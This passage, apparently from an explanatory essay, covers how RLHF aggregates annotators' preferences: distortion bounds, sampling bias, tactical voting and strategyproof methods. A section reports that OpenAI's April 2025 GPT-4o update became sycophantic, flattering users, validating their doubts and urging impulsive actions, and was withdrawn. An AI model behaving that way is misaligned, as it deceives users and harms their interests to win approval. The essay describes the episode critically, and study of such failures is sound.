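The theorems also hold the features fixed, while developers often train the features along with the final layer. The theorems therefore show that a reward model that minimises the loss can violate unanimous preferences, but they do not show that large reward models often do. A developer can check by counting the pairs on which all annotators agreed but the reward model reverses their ranking. Some reversals would be harmless, because small groups can agree by chance. If the population is split 60/40, five random annotators will be unanimous about 9% of the time.

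Hollender and Kraiczy concede that unanimity is unlikely with many annotators, but they are thinking of cases where the voters are principles instead of people. Developers often judge responses against a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and each principle can be treated as a voter. A reversal would then give a higher reward to a response that is both less helpful and more toxic than another.

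### Changing the comparisons or the model

Hollender and Kraiczy also found a way to restore unanimity for linear rewards without changing the loss. The direction of a comparison is which features differ between the two responses and in what proportion, and its length is how far apart the responses are. If the comparisons cover every direction evenly and all have the same length, the fitted reward respects every unanimous preference, including those on pairs that nobody compared. The only requirement on the annotators is that at least two have different priorities.

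With perfectly even data, the loss depends only on the size of the reward's weights and how closely their direction matches each annotator's. A reward that reverses a unanimous preference cannot be the best fit, because turning its weights towards that preference would bring them closer in direction to every annotator's and reduce the loss.

A developer can easily make the lengths equal by rescaling the difference between two responses before computing the loss. Making the coverage even is much harder, because it requires reweighting the existing comparisons or collecting new ones, and a language model usually represents a text with thousands of features. Perfect coverage still does not guarantee that the reward follows majorities. Hollender and Kraiczy are not sure that the reward should follow majorities, because a few votes could then reverse it completely.

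Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, take the features and comparisons as given and ask how far a linear reward falls short. Suppose three responses have a single feature, with values 0, 1 and 2. A linear reward can rank them in ascending or descending order, but can never put the middle one first. If the reward equals the feature value, adding a separate correction of 1.001 to the middle response puts it first, because the rewards become 0, 2.001 and 2.

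Their method finds the smallest total correction that makes the rewards respect every unanimous preference and as many majority preferences as possible without creating a cycle. Such a correction exists whatever the annotators prefer, but in the worst cases its total size grows with the square of the number of responses.

Each correction applies to only one response, so it doesn't help with the new responses that a system writes during training. Nasipuri and colleagues add a second method, which also penalises the linear part for each comparison it gets wrong on its own. They tested it on a data set that records each annotator's choices separately. The gain was modest, with the linear part contradicting 16% fewer unanimous and majority preferences than an ordinary linear Bradley-Terry model.

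### How much satisfaction a count can lose

Rankings and plain comparisons also leave out how strongly people feel. In the running example, the majority chooses A, but when the scores are rescaled from 1–5 to 0–1, A has a mean satisfaction of 0.6 and B has 0.85. Choosing A gives people about 70% of the satisfaction that B would.

The loss could be far worse with the same majority. Suppose the three people who prefer A value A at 0.01 and B at 0, while the other two value B at 1 and A at 0. A still wins three votes to two, but mean satisfaction is 0.006 with A and 0.4 with B.

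The *welfare loss ratio* measures this risk. It is the highest value, over all the populations a method might face, of

best attainable mean satisfaction ÷ mean satisfaction with the method's choice

A ratio of 1 means that the method always finds the best option. Researchers usually call this ratio distortion. *Distortion of AI Alignment* applied it to standard training and Nash learning. Like any average of scores, distortion is meaningful only if one person's satisfaction can be compared with another's. It also depends on where the scale's zero is. For example, B's advantage over A is 0.85 / 0.6 = 1.42 on the rescaled scores but 4.4 / 3.4 = 1.29 on the original ones.

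### Why inconsistent annotators can help

If people always chose the response they liked better, however slight the difference, comparisons would not show how strongly they preferred it, and the ratio could be unlimited. *Distortion of AI Alignment* instead assumes that each person's choices follow their own Bradley-Terry model. Someone whose satisfaction with two responses is u and v, each between 0 and 1, chooses the first with probability σ(γ(u − v)), where γ measures how reliably people choose the response they like better.

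Under this assumption, people with weak preferences often choose the response they like less, so strong preferences have more effect on the total. With γ = 4.6, each of the three annotators who slightly prefer A picks it 76% of the time, while each of the two who strongly prefer B picks B 99% of the time. A's expected share is 46%, so B wins. With γ = 10, the annotators are more reliable and the three pick A 92% of the time. A's expected share rises to 55%, so A wins even though it is the less satisfying choice.

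Even so, some loss is unavoidable if each person makes only one comparison. In one example, γ = 4.6 and 19% of people value one special response at 1 and all others at 0. The remaining 81% value the special response at 0 and each of the others at 0.1. The first group nearly always chooses the special response and the second chooses it 39% of the time, so it wins about half of its comparisons. Every other pair also splits evenly, so no method can pick out the special response from these data. Yet its mean satisfaction is 0.19, compared with 0.08 for each other response.

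The paper proves that, when there are many responses, no method can guarantee a ratio below

γ / (4σ(γ) − 2)

Nash learning achieves exactly this ratio. The proof is short. Let L = ¼ and ℓ = (σ(γ) − ½) / γ. For any two systems, the first one's vote share against the second satisfies

share − ½ ≤ γ × (L × mean satisfaction with the first − ℓ × mean satisfaction with the second)

A system trained by Nash learning gets at least half the votes against every rival within the same limit on drift, including the one with the highest mean satisfaction. With the Nash system first and that rival second, the left side of the inequality is at least zero. The highest mean satisfaction is therefore at most L/ℓ times what Nash learning achieves, where L/ℓ is the formula above.

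Standard training with no limit on drift picks the Borda winner. The proof for this case requires a similar step twice, and the guarantee is the square of that ratio.

| γ | Chance of choosing a response worth 0 over one worth 1 | Nash learning | Standard training, upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12% | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 4.6 | 1% | 2.3 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 5.0 | 25 |

The true worst case for standard training is somewhere between the last two columns. At γ = 4.6, Nash learning always achieves at least 43% of the best possible satisfaction, while the proven minimum for standard training is 18%. Both figures are for the least favourable possible population, and the gap between the methods may be much smaller for real populations.

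### When the drift limit makes things worse

The guarantee for Nash learning still holds with a limit on drift. The guarantee for standard training does not. A small population shows what goes wrong, again with γ = 4.6:

| Response | Value to 96% of people | Value to 4% of people | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite | 1 | 0 | 0.96 |
| Mild | 0.22 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Niche | 0 | 1 | 0.04 |

Suppose that nearly all the comparisons in the data include the favourite. The mild response beats it 4.6% of the time and the niche response 4.9% of the time, because the few people who love the niche response choose it reliably. The niche response therefore gets a slightly higher reward. This matters if the starting system almost never writes the favourite and the drift limit keeps it rare. Training then moves the system towards the niche response, although 70% of people would prefer the mild one and its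 mean satisfaction is five times as high.

That factor of five is just within the earlier upper limit of 5.5. With γ = 10, however, the ratio for a similar population exceeds 600, far beyond the earlier limit of 25, and the paper proves that the ratio can grow exponentially with γ. If the developer does not choose the two responses in each pair independently, the ratio has no upper limit. Nash learning avoids the mistake here because it uses the direct comparison between the mild and niche responses.

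The example depends on a mismatch between the responses people compared and the ones the system can write. A developer can reduce that mismatch by collecting comparisons of the system's recent output. The paper does not settle how badly standard training can do when the two match exactly. Standard training may also do better than these bounds suggest. Nika Haghtalab, one of the paper's three authors, co-wrote a 2026 follow-up subtitled *RLHF Is a Decent Utilitarian Aligner*.

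Chatbot Arena has the same problem because it ranks language models by fitting a Bradley-Terry model to users' votes. Its top model could in principle satisfy the average user much less than a lower-ranked one. The site also shows new and highly ranked models more often than others, and this kind of uneven pairing removes the upper limit.

### Asking each person a little more

Asking each person two questions of the same kind, instead of one, recovers some of the lost information. A single answer per person can't distinguish an indifferent population from one split evenly into two firm camps. A second answer can, because indifferent people give matching answers half the time, while members of the camps always do.

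Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) proved a general version of this in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*. They assume that each person's satisfaction is a weighted sum of a response's features, with weights that differ between people. One comparison per person is then enough to find the response with the highest mean satisfaction. This is consistent with the earlier limit, which allows people's satisfaction to follow any pattern. Here, the shared features let answers about some responses reveal how people value others. But one comparison per person cannot show how unequally satisfaction is spread. For example, a response worth 2 to everybody has the same mean as one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. Two comparisons per person, or one graded comparison, reveal the whole distribution of preferences, so a developer could also give extra weight to the least satisfied people.

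To benefit from asking each person a second question, the developer has to record which answers came from the same person and use a method that takes this into account. Most current methods pool all the comparisons, so the second question doesn't help them. *Distortion of AI Alignment* proves that its lower limit still applies to Borda and Nash learning however many comparisons each person makes.

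Another option is to show three responses and ask for the best. Suppose half the population ranks the responses A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. Every pair splits 50/50, as it would if people ranked them at random. But when people choose the best of three, nobody picks B, whereas a third would if rankings were random. Halpern and colleagues report a result by Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues that, under certain assumptions, best-of-three choices are enough to learn essentially everything about how preferences vary across a population.

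Developers can also record how long each choice takes, which adds no work for the annotator. Halpern and colleagues cite research by Echenique, Fallah and Jordan on using these times to estimate how strongly people prefer an option. People tend to decide quickly when they clearly prefer one option and slowly when the options are close. In the running example, the two annotators who strongly prefer B would probably choose it at once, and the three who slightly prefer A might hesitate. But long responses take longer to read, and some people are generally slower, so a developer would need to compare each time with the same person's usual time for pairs of similar length.

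## Who votes, and votes cast to change the result

An aggregation rule can combine only the ballots collected, so its result depends on who voted. About 40 contractors supplied the rankings for InstructGPT, and systems built the same way now serve hundreds of millions of people. Halpern and colleagues point out that a reward model has to generalise from its sample of annotators to all users.

### Four sources of votes

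*Hired annotators* usually come through a crowdsourcing site or a contracting firm, such as Mechanical Turk, Upwork or Scale AI. They judge whatever they are given, so the developer controls how many votes each prompt gets. The firm's hiring determines who votes, and developers rarely justify that choice publicly. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), technical reports often explain such decisions only partly or implicitly, or not at all.

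*Volunteers* vote because the subject interests them, like the visitors who judged self-driving car accidents on the Moral Machine website. They cost little, but their views may differ from those of people who don't care about the subject.

Users can react to a response while doing something else. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) uses heart emoji reactions as the training signal, on the grounds that they are plentiful, clearly positive and correlated with measures such as whether users come back. The correlation is weak evidence of quality, since people may also come back to a system that flatters them.

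*Forum members* who upvote a comment on a site such as Reddit are helping to decide which comments other readers see first, not trying to train an AI system. They upvote jokes as well as correct answers. A comment's total also depends on how many people saw it. Early comments have longer to collect votes, and comments near the top get more readers and so more votes. A developer who turns upvotes into comparisons can reduce this bias by keeping only pairs in which the later comment has more upvotes. Developers usually can't weight votes by who cast them, because forums seldom reveal who the voters were.

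### When only some people answer

*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) cites a deployed language model whose quality appeared to be 34% based on user feedback but was estimated at 83% after correction. If every response is either good or bad and users judge correctly, they must have been about 9.5 times as likely to leave feedback on a bad response as on a good one.

Training suffers most when the chance of voting differs between responses to the same prompt. Suppose a flattering reply and a critical one would each satisfy 80% of users. Dissatisfied users press thumbs down 5% of the time in both cases. Satisfied users press thumbs up 5% of the time for the flattering reply but 1% of the time for the critical one. Thumbs up then make up 80% of the votes on the flattering reply and 44% of the votes on the critical one.

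The standard correction is *post-stratification*. The developer divides users into groups, estimates the result within each group, and averages the estimates using the groups' true sizes. Suppose half of all users are over 40, but only 100 of 1,000 votes come from them. If 80% of the younger voters and 30% of the older ones approve of a response, its raw approval is 75% and its corrected approval is 55%. Each older voter's vote counts nine times as much as a younger voter's, which makes the corrected figure about as precise as one from 360 equally weighted votes.

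Recruiting a set number of people from each group (*stratified sampling*) avoids this loss of precision. Conitzer and colleagues also suggest using the methods for selecting citizens' assemblies, or letting people elect representatives to judge for them. But neither quotas nor weights help if the people who vote differ from the rest of their group. If older users who dislike a response leave without voting, giving the remaining older voters more weight can increase the error.

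### More votes from some people than others

Pooling comparisons gives more influence to people who vote more often. If the two annotators who prefer B in the running example each compare A and B twice, and the other three each compare them once, B wins by four votes to three. In a simple pool of PRISM scores, the most active participant would have 24 times the influence of the least active. Dividing the weight of each vote by the number of votes that person cast corrects this.

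A small imbalance between groups can determine which response a system produces. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* considers several groups of almost equal size, each with its own favourite response and no preference among the rest. It proves that if one group is slightly larger than the others, standard training and Nash learning both always produce that group's favourite. Recruiting just enough people from another group to make it the largest would switch the output entirely to that group's favourite.

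In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) assume that satisfaction is a weighted sum of a response's features, and that the finished system faces the same pairs of options as the annotators did. They show that, under these assumptions, training on pooled labels satisfies each person, on average, exactly as much as picking one annotator at random for each question and following that annotator's choice, with the chance of being picked proportional to the number of labels supplied. A developer who knows who gave each label can reweight the labels to reach any weighted average of people's preferences. If everybody has equal weight on every question, at most one outcome is possible, whatever questions the developer asks.

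Weights can also protect people whom averaging would harm. Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated the preferences of 2,387 annotators from Community Alignment. Both ordinary training and maximising average satisfaction left some of them worse off than random choices would have. Setting a minimum level of satisfaction for everybody amounts to giving extra weight to those who would otherwise fall below it. Average satisfaction fell as the minimum rose, and a small number of people accounted for the decrease.

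*Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same problem in choosing whom to ask. AI simulators can label comparisons cheaply, but they imitate some people less accurately than others. Its method therefore collects a limited number of human labels where the estimated gain is largest, taking into account how well the existing labels represent each person.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

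In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the update's changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI also acknowledged that user feedback can favour agreeable responses.

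In voting terms, OpenAI had added a score ballot with two levels and let users choose whether to vote. They judged answers to their own prompts and could vote immediately, before any bad advice had consequences. The forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes an earlier statement in which the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

OpenAI's checks before release relied partly on the same kind of voter. It gave the new model to a small number of users, and their thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage all seemed favourable. Its other evaluations also looked good, but none that it used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users had liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

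OpenAI finished the release on 25 April. Two days later it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on 28 April it began restoring the previous version. It has since promised to block releases over behavioural problems even when user tests look good.

It is unclear how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs ratings, because the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher who co-wrote the InstructGPT paper, considers any use of thumbs-up data risky, in a comment quoted by *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*. A milder conclusion seems better supported, which is that thumbs ratings are useful for finding failures, but a developer who trains on them should not rely on the same users' approval to test the result.

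### The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem

ChatGPT's users presumably voted according to their real preferences. Other voters may misreport theirs to get a better result, which is called *tactical* or *strategic voting*. A voting rule is *strategyproof* if no voter can ever gain by misreporting.

The philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved in the 1970s that almost no voting rule is strategyproof. Their theorem covers rules that accept every possible set of ranked ballots and always pick a single winner. If at least three responses can win, then one of these is true:

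- One particular voter's favourite always wins.
- On some set of ballots, a voter can get a result they prefer by submitting a false ranking.

The theorem does not apply to a majority vote between two responses, because voting for the one you like less can only help it win. Gibbard proved a more general result that also covers score ballots. Unless there is a dictator or only two possible outcomes, a voter's best ballot sometimes depends on how the others vote. Neither result shows how often tactical voting would succeed.

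### Tactical ballots from the five annotators

With honest ballots, Borda selects B in the running example, with 7 points to A's 6. If the three annotators who prefer A falsely rank B last, A wins with 6 points, ahead of C with 5 and B with 4. A also wins if only two of them do this. A reward model fitted to the ballots, including the three false ones, would score A 0.54 above B, rather than 0.31 below B as with the honest ballots.

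The tactic is risky because it helps C. If the two who prefer B expect it, they can rank C first, B second and A last. C then wins with 7 points, against 6 for A and 2 for B. These two have avoided A, the response they like least, but all five annotators prefer B to C.

Score voting is just as easy to manipulate here. If the three who prefer A lower their score for B from 4 to 1, its mean falls from 4.4 to 2.6 and A leads with 3.4. Again, two of them would be enough. The other two cannot counter this, because they already give A the lowest score and B the highest. Once everybody exaggerates, each person has equal weight in the choice between A and B, so score voting gives the same result as a majority vote and the information about strength of preference is lost.

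When all five annotators vote honestly, the median and majority rules both select A. The two who prefer B cannot change this by voting differently, because A's median stays at 5, B's stays at 4, and A keeps three of the five first places.

The rules also differ in how much one annotator can gain by exaggerating:

| Rule | Largest effect of exaggeration by one annotator |
|---|---|
| Mean of n scores from 1 to 5 | Moves a response's mean by 4/n |
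| Median of an odd number of scores | Moves it to the next score in order |
| Borda with K responses | Turns a one-point lead on the ballot into K − 1 points |
| Majority vote between two responses | None, since an honest vote already has full weight |

When voters rank nine responses under Borda scoring, one exaggerated ballot that puts X first and Y last can do as much for X against Y as eight honest ballots that rank X just above Y. Long rankings save reading time but give voters more room to vote tactically.

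Conitzer and colleagues give an example of how using the median protects against exaggerated scores. Two annotators score a response 6 out of 10, and a third thinks it deserves 3. If the third reports 0 instead, the mean falls from 5 to 4, but the median stays at 6. Someone who only wants the median to be as close as possible to their own score can never do better than to report that score honestly.

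That protection can fail when the highest median decides the winner. In the earlier example, P won with a median of 4 to Q's 3. One annotator had given P a 2 and Q a 3. That annotator could have made Q win by raising Q's score to 5, which would have lifted Q's median to 5.

Majority rules are vulnerable to votes cast to change the result when there is a cycle. For example, if four of nine annotators rank A > B > C, three rank B > C > A, and two rank C > A > B, Kemeny and Schulze both select A. The three who rank A last prefer C to A, and they can make C win by moving it above B, which gives C five of the nine first places.

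### Who has a motive

Most hired annotators have little reason to vote tactically. They don't usually see other people's ballots, they may not know the aggregation rule, and one person's votes barely affect the finished system. Their pay can create a different motive. If the firm checks their answers against those of colleagues or the developer, someone with an unusual opinion does best to hide it and guess the expected answer. The data will then show less disagreement than there is.

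People have a stronger motive to vote strategically when they care about the outcome and understand how votes are counted. Examples include political groups that rate fact-checks and companies whose models compete in a public ranking. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats annotators as strategic once they understand the rule. It cites a proof by Siththaranjan and colleagues that the Borda count implicit in reward-model training can give annotators an incentive to misreport their preferences. Keeping the rule or the other ballots secret may reduce strategic voting, but Conitzer and colleagues warn that developers often cannot guarantee that voters won't learn them. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the count.

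On websites that let anyone vote, one person may also use many accounts or organise others to vote together. A rule is *false-name-proof* if nobody can gain by voting under several identities. A simple majority vote between two responses is strategyproof but not false-name-proof. Public sites therefore have to limit duplicate accounts and look for coordinated voting, whatever rule they use.

### Rewarding honesty

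*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes payment schemes that encourage honest opinions when nobody can check the answer. In one, the *Bayesian truth serum*, people also predict how others will answer, and they earn more for answers that turn out to be more common than predicted. Payment may make people more careful, but someone with a political or commercial interest in the result might gladly give up the money.

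Another approach is to weight annotators differently to encourage them to report truthfully. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) lists work on this by Hao and Duan, whose method gradually identifies the most accurate annotator. This makes sense for questions with a right answer but not for conflicts of taste.

In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) looked for a method that needs no payments. They first showed how one annotator can manipulate a method that maximises total satisfaction. In their example, two responses differ in two features.

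| Response | First feature | Second feature |
|---|---|---|
| E | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| F | 0.75 | 0 |

Ann values only the first feature and Ben values only the second. If both report honestly, E wins with a total satisfaction of 1, against 0.75 for F. But if Ann pretends to dislike the second feature as much as she likes the first, the reported totals become 0.5 for E and 0.75 for F, so F wins. Ann gains 0.25 and Ben loses 0.5. In the worst case, a single dishonest annotator can reduce total satisfaction from nearly the maximum to almost nothing.

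Preventing this entirely can do just as much harm. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that no strategyproof method for k annotators can guarantee more than 1/k of the best attainable satisfaction, which is 20% for five annotators and 2.5% for 40. Suppose each annotator has a different favourite, worth 1 to them and almost nothing to anybody else, while a compromise is worth almost 1 to everybody. Letting one annotator decide gives a total value of about 1, but the compromise would give nearly k. By the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, the only other strategyproof option is to restrict the choice to two fixed responses, and the compromise may not be one of them. The limit also applies to rules that use chance.

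Their own method leaves annotators a small incentive to lie. It fits a separate reward model for each annotator, takes the median of their weights for each feature, and allows cautiously for errors in the estimates. An annotator gains little by exaggerating a weight, for the same reason that exaggerating a score does not move a median. This incentive shrinks as each annotator supplies more comparisons. However, the proof assumes that the system can adjust every feature independently, which is doubtful for qualities such as brevity and completeness.

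Kleine Buening and colleagues also conclude that their method approaches the best attainable satisfaction as the numbers of annotators and comparisons grow. This can hold only if the median preference is close to the mean. In the running example, A's score minus B's is +1 for three annotators and −4 for two. The median is +1, which favours A, and the mean is −1, which favours B. Adding annotators in the same proportions would change neither the median nor the mean.

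### What honesty costs on real data

The lottery that resembles pooled training is called a *random dictatorship* when its odds are fixed in advance. It is strategyproof because an annotator's answer matters only if the lottery draws that annotator, in which case an honest answer produces the result the annotator prefers. With equal odds for the five annotators, it would choose A 60% of the time and B 40%. On the 0-to-1 scale, it would provide about 18% less satisfaction than B.

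Wojtowicz and colleagues calculated the loss for preferences fitted to four sets of real choices.

| Choices about | Share of the best attainable satisfaction lost |
|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 15.7% |
| Language model responses | 26.0% |
| Food donations | 31.0% |
| Self-driving car accidents | 41.8% |

In theory the loss can be almost total when a few people care intensely and a large majority slightly prefers the opposite. None of the four data sets had that pattern, and the loss was smaller where majorities were larger.

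Because pooled training resembles this lottery, Wojtowicz and colleagues conclude that it is also strategyproof if annotators always choose the option they like better. But their result requires the finished system to give each of two responses about as often as the annotators chose it. With a weak drift penalty, the system almost always gives the response with a narrow lead, so an annotator has a reason to submit a false ranking to create that lead.

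A random dictatorship follows a malicious voter whenever it draws one, which is unacceptable for safety questions, and a person with ten accounts has ten chances of being drawn. For most training projects, recruiting a representative group, giving each person equal total weight and asking people to compare two responses at a time will probably do more good than adopting a strategyproof rule.
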